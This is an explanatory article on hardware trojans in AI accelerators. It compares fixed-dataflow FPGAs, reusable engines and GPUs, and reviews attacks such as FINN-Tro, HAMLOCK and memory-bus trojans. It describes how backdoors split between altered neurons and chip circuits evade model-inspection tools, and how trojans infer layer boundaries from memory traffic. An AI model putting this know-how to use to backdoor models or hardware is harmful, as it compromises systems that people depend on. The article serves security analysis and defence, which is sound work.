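# Hardware trojans in datacenter GPUs and edge AI accelerators: why targeted payloads are harder on programmable chips

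## Hardware trojans, AI accelerators and what a payload has to know

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuitry during design, manufacture or packaging. It has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) separates combinational triggers, which fire when certain internal signals coincide, from sequential triggers, which fire only after a series of events over many clock cycles and often use a counter. In both cases the attacker wants a rare condition, because engineers would notice a trojan that activated during factory testing. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which presents a tool for finding trojans in chip source code, sorts payloads into four effects: changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance.

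Neural networks mostly run on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Researchers have built trojans into a number of these, usually small designs with circuits tailored to one network or one fixed way of moving data. The graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google tensor processing units (TPUs) used in datacenters are programmable, and the same circuits run thousands of models. If nothing in a GPU's circuitry records what its numbers represent, a payload that makes a model misread a stop sign should be hard to build into it, while one that corrupts results or copies data should remain comparatively easy.

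In machine learning, "trojan" can also mean a poisoned model, in which an attacker has planted a hidden behaviour by tampering with the training data. *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) uses the word in both senses. A hardware trojan can leave the model file untouched, in which case inspecting the file won't reveal the trojan.

### Who could insert one

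Engineers describe a chip in source text at register-transfer level (RTL). Software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates and then a physical layout, which a factory makes in silicon. Most companies buy some finished blocks from outside vendors instead of writing all the RTL themselves. *Evil from Within*, by Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, lists four parties who could tamper with a chip: the designer, the vendor of a bought-in block, someone who intercepts the design files in transit, and the manufacturer. One of them can often do so alone. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) adds the design tools as another point of attack. Its attacker is a rogue employee or an intruder who alters the compiler that turns neural networks into circuits.

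The work needed to understand the chip depends on the attacker's position. An engineer with the RTL can read signal names and find the buffer that holds a model's parameters in minutes. Someone at the factory receives the layout as geometric shapes and has to reconstruct their function first. A payload against a neural network may also require knowledge of the model, which on a programmable chip is in neither the RTL nor the layout.

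### One small layer

A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, and passes on the sums. The numbers that flow through are activations, and they change with every input. The numbers they meet are weights, which training has fixed. Take the last layer of a network that reads traffic signs, cut down to three activations and two possible answers, with these weights:

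| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Right of way" | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a photograph produces the activations 2, 1 and 3. The score for "stop" is 2×1 + 1×1 + 3×2 = 9, and the score for "right of way" is 2×3 + 1×(−1) + 3×0 = 5. These raw scores are called logits. The network picks the larger one and answers "stop". A language model's final step is similar, but it computes a logit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

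Memory is a single line of addresses, so software has to flatten the table before storing it. The weights become 1, 1, 2, 3, −1, 0 if stored row by row, or 1, 3, 1, −1, 2, 0 if stored column by column. This choice is the data layout, and both versions give correct answers as long as the program reads the numbers in the order in which it wrote them. But the layout changes what an attacker achieves by altering a given stored number. Setting the third number to zero in the row-by-row version lowers the "stop" logit from 9 to 3, so the network answers "right of way". In the column-by-column version, the same change lowers the logit only from 9 to 8, and the network still answers "stop".

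Working accelerators arrange data in complicated ways. *A Parameterizable Convolution Accelerator for Embedded Deep Learning Applications* (Mousouliotis and Keramidas, 2026) describes a design for image networks built around convolutions, which are layers that slide small filters across a picture. The accelerator receives all of an image's activations for one position before moving to the next, but it receives the weights filter by filter. When a layer's weights exceed the memory on the chip, the system splits the layer into several smaller convolutions and streams the activations in again for each. Larger chips also break matrices into small blocks, called tiles, and process them one at a time. As a result, the circuit may hold only part of a layer at any moment.

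The number format, or precision, is another choice. The eight bits 01000000 stand for 64 as an integer, 1 as a fixed-point number with six binary places, and 2 in a common 8-bit floating-point format. Developers often quantize a finished model, which means converting it to a format with fewer bits to save memory and time. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives the typical case as a conversion from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers. The accelerator of Mousouliotis and Keramidas uses 8-bit numbers whose binary point can sit in different places for different groups of values, so a weight's bits alone do not determine its value. Quantization done well barely changes a model's answers, but it replaces nearly every stored bit pattern, so a circuit that an attacker had built to recognise the original weights would find no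 match.

### Three kinds of machine on one scale

Accelerators differ in how much of the model is present in the circuit and how much arrives later as data or instructions.

Fixed-dataflow accelerators are at one end of the range. The survey *Toolflows for Mapping Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs* (Venieris, Kouris and Bouganis, 2018) describes designs with a separate hardware block for each layer, chained into a pipeline through which data always moves in the same order. Most of these run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose internal wiring an engineer can change after manufacture by loading a new configuration file. FINN, a widely used tool of this type, generates what Xilinx's *Dataflow compiler for QNN inference on FPGAs* describes as a physical representation of the network, and its makers state that it is not a general-purpose accelerator. Some tools, such as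 Haddoc2, which the survey also covers, go further and build the trained weights into the circuit as constants, so anyone who has the circuit effectively has the model. Where a weight is zero, the design software deletes the multiplication.

The reusable accelerator is in the middle of the scale. It has one computing engine, which runs a network's layers in turn as a host processor sends each layer's weights and activations together with instructions. In Angel-Eye, one of the engines that Venieris and colleagues cover, a compiler translates each network into a different instruction sequence, and the hardware doesn't change. The engine of Mousouliotis and Keramidas performs only a few operations (two filter sizes, an optional cut-off of negative values, two kinds of pooling) and leaves everything else to the host. Activations enter through one input and weights through another, and separate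 signals give the filter size for the current layer. An attacker who studied this engine would know which wires carry weights, but wouldn't know whose weights they were or what they did.

A GPU or TPU is at the other end of the range. It runs any kernel that the software sends, where a kernel is a program that carries out one task, such as a matrix multiplication. Programmers and compilers choose the data layout, the tile size and, within the formats that the hardware supports, the precision. The operands of a GPU multiplier may be a weight and an activation, two activations, values from a weight update during training, or quantities from a weather simulation. TPUs are built around matrix arithmetic and so are less general than GPUs, but they also run compiled programs.

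Many designs fall between these positions. Some engines that process layers in turn have dimensions tuned to a single network, and Mousouliotis and Keramidas note that moving such an engine to a different network means reconfiguring the FPGA. Small devices also aren't always less programmable than datacenter hardware. Some embedded products use small GPUs, while AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas, a Toronto company that casts a model's weights into the transistors of a server chip. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), the company's first test chip served Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B at close to 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, which Taalas said was 73 times the rate of an Nvidia H200 GPU for a tenth of the power. AMD intends to install Taalas chips beside its own GPUs. If such hardware spreads, some datacenter chips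 will be as exposed to targeted payloads as any FPGA in a laboratory. Under this argument, any protection a GPU has comes from being programmable, whether or not it is in a datacenter.

### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between the bits a circuit handles and what those bits mean in the model. The phrase comes from virtual-machine security, where Peter Chen and Brian Noble used it in 2001. A hypervisor, the software layer beneath a virtual machine, handles memory pages and disk blocks, but the files and running programs that a security team cares about exist only in the operating system above it. Security tools that work at the hypervisor level rely on prior knowledge of how a particular operating system arranges its data, so a software update can break them.

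A trojan faces much the same problem as a hypervisor, but with tighter constraints. A hypervisor is software, with ample memory and regular updates, while a trojan has to fit into a small amount of extra circuitry without slowing the chip down. Warnecke and colleagues point out that machine-learning accelerators usually keep no record of the context in which they operate and process only excerpts of a model at a time. To change the right weight, a trojan must therefore first pick it out of a stream of similar, unlabelled numbers.

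The size of the gap depends on the machine. In a FINN-style pipeline it nearly closes at the last layer, because the block that computes the logits does nothing else, which is why Ahmed and colleagues place their trojan there. On a GPU, the same multipliers compute the logits and every other intermediate result. A trojan in a GPU could still use some information, however. Instructions have to specify a number format, for instance, and popular software libraries run the same operations in the same order millions of times a day. The argument that targeted payloads are harder on programmable chips therefore depends on how much of this regularity an attacker could exploit, and for how long.

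### Targeted and generic payloads

A targeted payload is meant to make a model behave in a chosen way, such as reading a stop sign as right of way. A generic payload corrupts results, halts the chip, or copies whatever data passes by, all without knowledge of the model. Xu and colleagues list attackers' goals that fit this division. "Model corruption" makes a model fail at everything and requires no understanding of the model, while "backdoor insertion" makes it fail on a chosen subset of tasks and normally requires a great deal of understanding. Model extraction, the theft of the model, is generic when the data is copied, since the thief can work out later what the bits mean.

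Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between these effects. Smith and Ingram state that trojans in GPUs or TPUs could enable model corruption, backdoors or the extraction of information. They cite the survey by Xu and colleagues, who warn that hardware attacks had so far concentrated on simpler architectures. All three effects are possible in principle, but that does not make them equally difficult to achieve, and a defender who plans for them as one threat will misjudge at least one of them.

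The division is one of degree. An attacker can flip random bits without knowing anything about the model, but corrupting only matrix multiplications takes some knowledge of how the chip does arithmetic. One payload in *FINN-Tro* adds a large constant to a single logit, so that an image classifier keeps giving the same answer. This payload is targeted because the attacker chooses the behaviour, but the attacker needs to know only the position of that answer in the output, not any of the trained weights. The traffic-sign attack of Warnecke and colleagues makes the network misread a stop sign when a particular pattern appears in the picture, and otherwise leaves it working normally. To do this, they had to obtain the model and compute which of its weights to replace.

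Where a payload acts matters too. Xu and colleagues sort payloads by whether they alter a network's input, arithmetic, intermediate results or output. Outputs are usually the easiest to interpret because people have agreed on what they mean. Position 3 stands for class 3, for example. The meaning of an intermediate value, such as the two-hundredth in the fifth layer, comes from training, and retraining from a new random start would generally change it.

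Generic payloads also have requirements. A payload that corrupts too much data crashes the program and prompts an engineer to investigate, and one that copies data must also get it out of the building. But these problems depend on the chip and the system around it, so the attacker doesn't have to solve them again for every new AI model.

### The timing problem

A designer who wants to hide a targeted payload in a programmable chip has to finish the design before the target exists. Designing an application-specific chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years, according to Shilov (2026) in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. OpenAI says its first chip, Jalapeño, took only nine months from initial design to tape-out, the point at which the finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16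 months because they start from the hiring of the first team members. After manufacture and installation, a chip usually stays in use for several years, during which its owner may replace the models many times.

Faster chip design shortens the initial forecast an attacker has to make, but the attacker still has to predict what the chip will run during its years of service. An attacker also gains little now that one company designs both the chip and the models. An insider there could guess future number formats or layer types better than an outsider could, but OpenAI describes Jalapeño as an accelerator that can support changing model architectures, which means its engineers avoided committing the hardware to a single model.

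When a circuit is built around one network, the network exists before the hardware is configured or made. Each new network on a FINN-style accelerator requires a new configuration file, so anyone who tampers with that step does so when the network already exists. Taalas also began with a finished model. Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that Llama 3.1 dates from mid-2024 and that the chip can run no other model, although customers can adjust it somewhat with small sets of add-on weights. An attacker inside that design process would have the real weights, and those weights would stay in the chip for as long as it worked. Changing the model requires new silicon, but only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ between versions, and SiliconANGLE reports a turnaround of roughly two months.

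On a programmable chip, the attacker can make up for missing information in three ways. One is to predict it, by relying on something that will probably still hold in several years. Number formats built into the hardware last as long as the chip, and the convention that a classifier ends in one score per class has outlived many generations of hardware. But data layouts can change with a library update, and exact weights change whenever the developer trains the model further. The predictions most likely to hold therefore tend to reveal the least about any particular model.

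Another way to get the missing knowledge is to add circuitry that recognises the target from the data passing through the chip. This takes up chip area, and a false match corrupts somebody else's work and may prompt an investigation. The remaining way is to supply the knowledge later. Warnecke and colleagues, who assume the model is unknown at insertion, do this by making the trojan programmable. This requires a second break-in, since somebody has to get the model and then reach the installed device. Many people can reach a car in a repair shop, but a server in a guarded datacenter is harder to reach, at least for an attacker without malicious software running there.

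Xu and colleagues call GPUs and TPUs a "moving target" because manufacturers keep revising the architectures. These revisions hinder an outsider who prepares an attack for one generation and then faces the next. They hinder someone on the design team less, because that person's trojan ships with the generation it was made for, although the models run on the chip will keep changing.

### Four questions for every case

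Published attacks use such different chips, networks and measures of success that their headline figures are hard to compare. Asking the same four questions about each attack makes the attacks comparable.

1. What did the attacker have to know? The answer may involve the chip, the model, or the software between them, and an attack that needs nothing from the model is generic whatever its title suggests.
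2. When did the attacker have to know it? Knowledge that can wait until after deployment avoids the timing problem, usually at the cost of further access.
3. How long did the knowledge stay valid? It may expire with the next fine-tuning run or library update, or last for the life of the chip.
4. How precise was the effect? Lower accuracy, one answer forced on every input, and one wrong answer on one kind of input are different achievements, even where all three appear as a successful attack.

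In the toy layer, an attacker who wants to turn "stop" into "right of way" by zeroing the third stored number has to know the weights, the row-by-row layout, and where in memory the layer begins before making the change. That knowledge stays accurate only until someone retrains the network, quantizes it or stores the table by columns. Zeroing the weight also changes the "stop" score for every photograph in which the third activation is not zero, including many the attacker did not mean to affect.

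## FINN-Tro and HAMLOCK: trojans built for one known network

An attacker has the greatest advantage when a chip runs only one network and the attacker has already seen it. Clements and Lao (2018) started from this case in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, which they believed to be the first study of its kind. In their scenario, a company wires a trained network's weights into a chip to increase speed and reduce power consumption, then sends the design to an outside factory. An attacker there could recover the architecture and every weight from the design, but not the company's training or test images.

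The attacker picks one image, one wrong answer and one layer, then uses a calculation to find a small set of neurons (units that each compute one activation) whose outputs would have to change for the later layers to produce that answer. The trojan changes those outputs only when the network processes the chosen image. Clements and Lao tried this on seven-layer networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). It worked in at least 95% of attempts whichever layer they chose, and the networks' answers to ordinary test images did not change.

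The attack needed far fewer changes in layers near the output. To make the network read an ordinary MNIST digit as a chosen wrong one, it had to alter about 28 neurons in the first layer, but only two or three in either of the last two. The abstract gives 0.03% of the fifth layer's neurons, about two of 5,880, as the share that must be altered to force a chosen answer. In the results, that figure is for the easier goal of causing any wrong answer, and forcing a chosen one took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons.

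Clements and Lao ran the experiments in software and only sketched the trojan circuits, so their results show how few values an attacker would have to change but don't measure how much circuitry the changes would take. The attack also depends on the exact values that one image produces inside one network. Those values never change if the weights are wired into the chip, but if the owner could load new weights, even a little extra training would shift them.

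### A separate circuit for every layer

FINN-Tro (Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) requires much less knowledge of the network, because the FINN compiler gives each layer its own computing unit. In the original design, described in *FINN* (Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues, 2016), each unit starts as soon as the previous one begins to produce output, and all the weights stay on the chip. The weights fit because FINN's networks use very few bits per number. *FINN-R* (Blott, Preusser and colleagues, 2018) calculates that reducing the object detector YOLOv2 to one-bit values shrinks it from 1.6 gigabits to 50 megabits.

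Designing the hardware for one network makes it fast. One early prototype classified 12.3 million MNIST images a second on a board that drew less than 25 watts. Umuroglu and colleagues considered that speed worth generating a new configuration file every time the network's structure changed.

In a classifier, the last unit therefore outputs the class scores for every image, as long as that configuration stays on the chip. A small block after it reports the class with the highest score. FINN-Tro changes the scores just before they reach that block.

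The tampered compiler inserts the malicious logic when it generates the circuit's source code. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the attacker has neither the user's training data nor the trained model, and the attack does not change the weights.

The attack was tested on a small feed-forward network for MNIST and a 12-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Both used one-bit values throughout and ran on a PYNQ-Z1, a development board with a modest FPGA. The trigger is a counter that either activates the payload on every fifth image or switches it on at the fifth image and leaves it on. A real attacker could make the wait much longer. One payload raises the score of one class by a large constant, another lowers the score of one class, and a third swaps the scores of two classes.

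| Payload | When it acts | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise one score | Every fifth image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise one score | From the fifth image on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | Every fifth image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two scores | From the fifth image on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower one score | Every fifth image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
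| Lower one score | From the fifth image on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

In the two lowest results, the network gives the same answer to every picture and is right about a tenth of the time because about a tenth of the pictures belong to that class. The accuracy figures alone make this look like total destruction. Accuracy is a poor measure of how targeted a payload is. Permanently lowering one score reduces accuracy by only 5 to 9 percentage points, but it should make the network almost stop giving one particular answer. In a product, that could do more harm than an obviously broken classifier.

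None of FINN-Tro's triggers depends on what is in the picture. The attacker can choose the network's answer and roughly when it appears, but not which pictures the network gets wrong. FINN-Tro therefore can't make a car misread stop signs while it reads everything else correctly. Ahmed and colleagues leave input-dependent triggers for future work.

The extra circuitry increased the number of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic elements, by at most 6.71% in the MNIST design and 2.50% in the larger CIFAR-10 design. The number of flip-flops, which store single bits, rose by at most 7.49% and 3.98%, respectively. The accelerators slowed by at most 3.5%, and power consumption changed by about a hundredth of a watt. An engineer might notice a 7% increase by comparing the design with a clean copy, but someone who has only used the tampered compiler wouldn't have one. FINN's checks missed the trojan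 because they run one input and then reset the design, so the count never reaches five.

### What a position can tell an attacker

The trojan's position in the circuit made knowledge of the weights unnecessary. In a reusable accelerator, the wires that carry class scores at the end of a run carry other data earlier, so a trojan there must detect which layer is running. The FINN compiler places the last unit itself, so that unit's location is already known.

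The compiler also determines the data layout. According to FINN's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the order in which numbers enter and leave the accelerator depends on how much parallel hardware the first and last layers have, and converting the data by hand "can be messy". An attacker inside the compiler can look up that order, which an outsider would have to reconstruct. The attacker can also choose the size of the constant without knowing the weights, because a unit that adds up 256 one-bit products can only produce scores within a certain range, which can be worked out from the width of the circuit.

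The attacker can't tell from a position alone which class it represents. The same payload, aimed at position 3, makes the MNIST network output "three" and the CIFAR-10 network output "cat", if the classes are in their usual order. In a private network whose list of classes the attacker has never seen, the payload would still force the same output for every picture, but the attacker wouldn't know which class it was. The attack is targeted only to the extent that the attacker knows or can guess the list.

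Hidden layers have fixed positions too, but an attacker who finds a neuron there still doesn't know what training has made it respond to. Clements and Lao had all the weights, so they could calculate each neuron's effect on the answer. HAMLOCK, a later attack, alters the model so that a few hidden neurons respond to something the attacker has chosen.

### HAMLOCK: half in the model, half in the chip

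*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides a backdoor between the model and the hardware. The attacker alters the weights of up to three neurons so that their activations become unusually high when a picture contains a small square patch. The patch has almost no effect on the rest of the model, and the model on its own still classifies pictures with the patch correctly. On the chip, one small circuit checks the activations of those neurons, and another raises the score of the attacker's chosen class when all of them are high. The misclassification requires both the altered model and the added circuits.

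This division makes the hardware much simpler. The kind of trojan Clements and Lao describe has to recognise the pattern of values that a particular image produces. Amgain and colleagues point out that extending this to any picture containing a certain patch would need far more circuitry, since each picture produces different values. In their design, the model detects the patch and signals it at a preset location, so the circuit has only a few bits to check.

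They tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic sign pictures in 43 classes, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks were the standard image classifiers LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. With one altered neuron, pictures with the patch received the attacker's chosen label 100% of the time on every dataset. With three altered neurons in different layers, which are harder for a defender to find, the rate was between 93% and 100%. Without the malicious hardware, the rate never exceeded 0.6%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by at most 2.8 percentage points.

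The circuits are tiny and stay the same size however large the network is. Design software for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process estimated that they added at most 0.10% to the area of any of the three accelerators. They added at most 0.05% to the power use of two accelerators and up to 3.39% to that of the VGG-16 accelerator, which the researchers had designed to be especially small.

Two tools that inspect models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, flagged none of the altered models. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that causes misclassification, and it missed them because the models don't misclassify the pattern. MNTD looks for statistical signs of tampering.

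HAMLOCK is much more precise than FINN-Tro, but the attacker has to know far more. Amgain and colleagues assume full access to the model's architecture and weights, a few ordinary pictures, and control over how the accelerator is designed or made. In one of their scenarios, the victim downloads an already altered model from a public repository and sends it to a malicious manufacturer. This requires the uploader and the manufacturer to work together, and the victim to choose that model out of many. In the other, simpler scenario, a company trains its own network and gives it to the manufacturer to put on a chip, and the manufacturer adds both halves of the attack.

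The manufacturer needs only a small sample of pictures for the three-neuron version. The researchers normally used 100, but the attack still worked 70% of the time on CIFAR-10 with only five. A customer who hands over the model therefore gains little protection by withholding most of its data.

### Why GPUs were out of scope

Amgain and colleagues explicitly exclude commercial GPUs. Their reason is that GPUs are for cloud and desktop computing, where the aim is to process as much as possible, while small devices need specialised chips to meet tight limits on energy and delay. It is a statement about the market, and it leaves open whether the attack would work on a GPU. (Researchers have other reasons for choosing FPGAs, including cost and access.)

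HAMLOCK also discusses accelerators that run several models. In a chip made for one network, each altered neuron corresponds to known hardware, so the attacker can put the checking circuit there. In a more general accelerator, the compiler decides which processing element computes each neuron. The researchers suggest planting trojans in a few processing elements and having the compiler send the altered neurons to them. They expect this to take little effort because, in their scenario, the attacker controls the vendor's software as well as its hardware. But they measured overhead only on three accelerators, each for a single network, and they report no test of the more general arrangement.

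So the attack can in principle move to a more programmable chip, but the attacker then has to keep control of the software while the attack runs, whereas the fixed chip requires access only before delivery. The trojan that Warnecke and colleagues put in Xilinx's DPU, a reusable accelerator, receives its instructions after installation, so the attacker doesn't need to know the model beforehand.

### What breaks when the owner changes something

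Whether the owner can load another network onto an existing FINN accelerator depends on where the compiler put the weights. According to the *Memory Modes* page of FINN's documentation, the compiler puts them in separate memory blocks by default, which can support updates during operation. It can also build them into the circuit as constants, which nobody can change while the circuit is running. An experimental mode streams them in from outside the accelerator.

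FINN-Tro would still work if the network received new weights but kept the same structure, because the last unit would still produce class scores for the trojan to alter. If the classes also changed, the payload would force whichever class now occupied the chosen position. If the structure changed, rebuilding the accelerator with a clean compiler would remove the trojan, but rebuilding it with the compromised compiler would insert the trojan in the last layer again, with no further action by the attacker.

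HAMLOCK would not work on a completely new network. Its circuit would be checking neurons that nobody had altered, so it might never activate again, or it might activate constantly. The simplest version only checks whether one neuron's value is positive, and an ordinary neuron in the same place could be positive for a large share of pictures. The chip would then keep giving the same answer, and someone would investigate the fault.

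Amgain and colleagues fine-tuned their altered models and pruned them, removing neurons that seemed unnecessary. The one-neuron attack, slightly adjusted to withstand pruning, still succeeded every time, and the three-neuron attack succeeded 89.5% to 100% of the time. The model already classifies pictures with the patch correctly, so training has no error to correct that would change the neurons that give the signal. An owner who regularly updates a network by training the previous version further could therefore keep the attack in place for years.

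A change of precision affects the two attacks differently. In FINN, engineers choose the precision of weights and activations separately for each layer, as *A2Q* (2023) explains, and the compiler builds each unit to match. Changing the precision therefore means generating a new circuit, which affects FINN-Tro in the same way as a new structure. HAMLOCK's circuits rely on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which use one bit for the sign and eight bits, called the exponent, for the rough size. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a circuit that reads those bits would read something else. A manufacturer who knew the format in advance could design for it, but with one-bit activations, such as those in the FINN-Tro experiments, no activation can be unusually high.

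The HAMLOCK results are limited evidence about small devices, because the published success rates come from a number format that many of those devices would not use. Amgain and colleagues studied these devices because they have tight limits on power and area, and the same limits lead engineers to use fewer bits. The recommended range for FINN is one to eight bits.

Reordering neurons leaves the network's answers unchanged. In the small traffic-sign layer, the activations 2, 1 and 3 gave scores of 9 for "stop" and 5 for "right of way". If the first two activations swap places and their weights move with them, the scores are still 9 and 5, but a circuit connected to the first activation now receives a 1 instead of a 2. The same swap in a hidden layer would leave HAMLOCK checking the wrong neuron. It would not affect FINN-Tro, which uses only the final scores, because an owner can't reorder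 those without also changing the list of class names.

Reordering the neurons therefore looks like an easy defence against HAMLOCK wherever the owner can load weights. Amgain and colleagues answer that an attacker can automatically adjust the model to match the hardware again. That works while the manufacturer is still preparing the model for the chip, but if the owner reorders the neurons after delivery, the attacker needs to regain access to the model.

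### Products that never change

Many small devices, however, never change the network they run. A sensor or camera may keep the one installed at the factory, in the same format and the same order, for the life of the product, so the attacker's knowledge stays valid throughout.

Good figures on how often such products change are hard to find, but medical devices offer a clue. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers agree a plan for certain future changes in advance, then make those changes without a new application. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. This suggests only that most of these manufacturers don't plan for frequent changes. The other 751 devices may still change, since their makers can apply for approval, and the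 count covers AI devices whatever chips they use.

There are also signs of movement in the other direction. Xilinx quotes the sensor maker SICK as saying that it is considering FINN for upcoming products and hopes to replace its current static implementations with flexible ones. In datacenters, Taalas is extending its one-model chips to larger models. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that the company's second chip is for models of around 20 billion parameters. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, HAMLOCK researcher Swarup Bhunia says he expects the method of monitoring activations to also work on language models running on FPGAs and custom chips. His group is now working on such attacks.

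The reply is a good one for chips made around a known network, but it addresses only how long the attacker's knowledge lasts, not when the attacker gets it. If a camera maker buys a general-purpose chip and never updates the software, the network also stays fixed, but an attacker would have had to build the trojan into the chip before the camera maker chose that network.

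## Memory-bus and programmable trojans: attacking an accelerator whose model is unknown

An attacker who must finish a trojan before the network is chosen can still get the missing information once the chip is in use. In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) described a trojan that uses a chip's memory traffic to detect when a new image is arriving. Warnecke and colleagues built a trojan with empty storage, which the attacker fills after obtaining the network. Both trojans are designed for reusable accelerators.

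### Finding the picture in the traffic

A small accelerator's own memory, typically 100 to 300 kilobytes according to Zhao and colleagues, can't hold a whole network. Weights, intermediate results and images therefore travel between the accelerator and separate memory chips. A memory controller handles this traffic, and many companies buy it ready-made. In this attack, the attacker is the controller's vendor, who doesn't know which network will run and can't alter the software that prepares it. But all the data and its addresses pass through the controller.

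Images make up very little of the memory-bus traffic, only 1.23% in a simulation of the image classifier AlexNet. A trojan has to find the image before looking for its trigger, because searching all the traffic would waste power and set the trojan off by mistake more often.

It does this by counting reads and writes. An accelerator keeps a layer's results on the chip until space runs out, so most writes come near the end of the layer, and a burst of them marks a boundary. The ratio of reads to writes also depends on the type of layer. Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers and end with fully connected ones, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. The last layer of VGG-16 reads about 4.1 million numbers to produce 1,000 scores. Its second convolutional layer reads about 3.2 million numbers and writes almost as many, assuming the chip reads each number once.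 A stretch of traffic with thousands of reads for every write is therefore probably the end of the network, and the next thing the accelerator fetches is probably a new picture.

The trigger is an image with a geometric pattern that repeats at many sizes, which is rare in ordinary photographs. Memory delivers an image in small pieces, and the trojan checks whether many of them look alike. This similarity largely survives the cropping and resizing that software applies before an image reaches the chip, while a few marked pixels might not.

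The trojan recognised every trigger image in the original tests, which included blurring, scaling, cropping and slight rotation. In harsher tests by Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, it still recognised 91% of heavily cropped, rotated and blurred images. About one in 5,000 of the 1.28 million ordinary photographs in ImageNet set it off. (The 2019 paper's text gives 0.2%, or one in 500, but its table and the follow-up both give 0.02%.) A second check of the same kind eliminated the false alarms.

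The original, generic payload replaces some of a layer's results with zeros as the accelerator writes them to memory. The researchers emulated this in software on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-34. Zeroing 30% of the values in ResNet's convolutional layers cut its accuracy by 95%. In fully connected layers, accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of zeros, so an attacker could keep the drop small enough that the model just seemed mediocre.

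### A chosen answer without the weights

Hu and colleagues also gave the memory trojan a targeted payload. For a set period after the trigger appears, the trojan alters images on their way to the accelerator. It blanks part of each image and puts an adversarial patch in the middle of the blank area. An adversarial patch is a small pattern that pushes image classifiers towards a particular answer. The researchers computed ten 16×16-pixel patches using four standard networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and Inception V3) and tested them on four others. The patches made these networks choose the attacker's answer, out of 1,000 classes, more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 2% without the blanking.

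This result shows that a targeted payload does not always require the victim's weights. The attack is possible because a picture, like a class score, has an agreed meaning, and because networks trained on the same pictures tend to make similar mistakes. But the four victims (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-34 and ResNet-152) were close relatives of the networks that the researchers used to compute the patches, and they all sorted pictures into the same 1,000 classes. A private network with its own classes might respond very differently.

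The memory controller's vendor would therefore have to guess, before the chip is made, what kind of classifier it would run and at least one of the classes. The payload also depends on how software arranges the picture in memory. Hu and colleagues tested it with one common layout, in which each pixel's colour values are adjacent, and expect that an attacker could adapt it to others. The blank area takes up 16 kilobytes, about 11% of a 224-by-224 colour picture at one byte per colour value, and the trojan pushes every picture towards the same answer while the payload is active.

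Amgain and colleagues criticise earlier trojans, including the memory trojan, for doing too much pattern matching in hardware. Their HAMLOCK circuits occupy 71 to 100 square micrometres, while the memory trojan occupies about 807 with the generic payload and 2,161 with the targeted one, even though Hu and colleagues assumed a finer manufacturing process. But the larger version adds only 0.24% to the memory controller's area. The criticism matters more for very small chips, or for an attacker who wants to recognise many triggers.

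### What has to stay the same

Hu and colleagues tested how reliably the end of a network stands out by simulating three accelerator configurations, based on Google's first TPU, the research chip Eyeriss and the default settings of the SCALE-Sim simulator. They ran several families of image classifier, including VGG, ResNet, GoogLeNet and MobileNet, and a version of VGG with fewer fully connected layers. The ratio of reads to writes fell by a factor of thousands or more at the end of a network, compared with a factor of at most two between most pairs of layers.

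The method works without the weights because it relies on these regularities:

- The accelerator finishes one layer before starting the next, or combines only convolutional layers.
- Intermediate results are too large for the chip, so bursts of writes appear at the ends of layers.
- The network ends with a fully connected layer and begins with a layer that has few weights.
- After the last layer, the accelerator reads a new picture from the memory that the trojan monitors.
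- Pixel values cross the memory bus unencrypted, in pieces that preserve the trigger's pattern.

These are habits of people who design classifiers and accelerators, so they outlast any one set of weights, and a trojan built around them needs no second break-in. But the attacker has to guess the right habits when designing the trojan and can't correct the guess later. The method would probably fail on language models. When one generates text for a single user, nearly every layer reads a large block of weights and writes few results, so a high ratio of reads to writes wouldn't identify the last layer.

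However, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, notes that language models produce their own predictable sequence of memory accesses because they generate text one token at a time. The survey describes adapting known attacks to these patterns inside protected hardware as an open problem.

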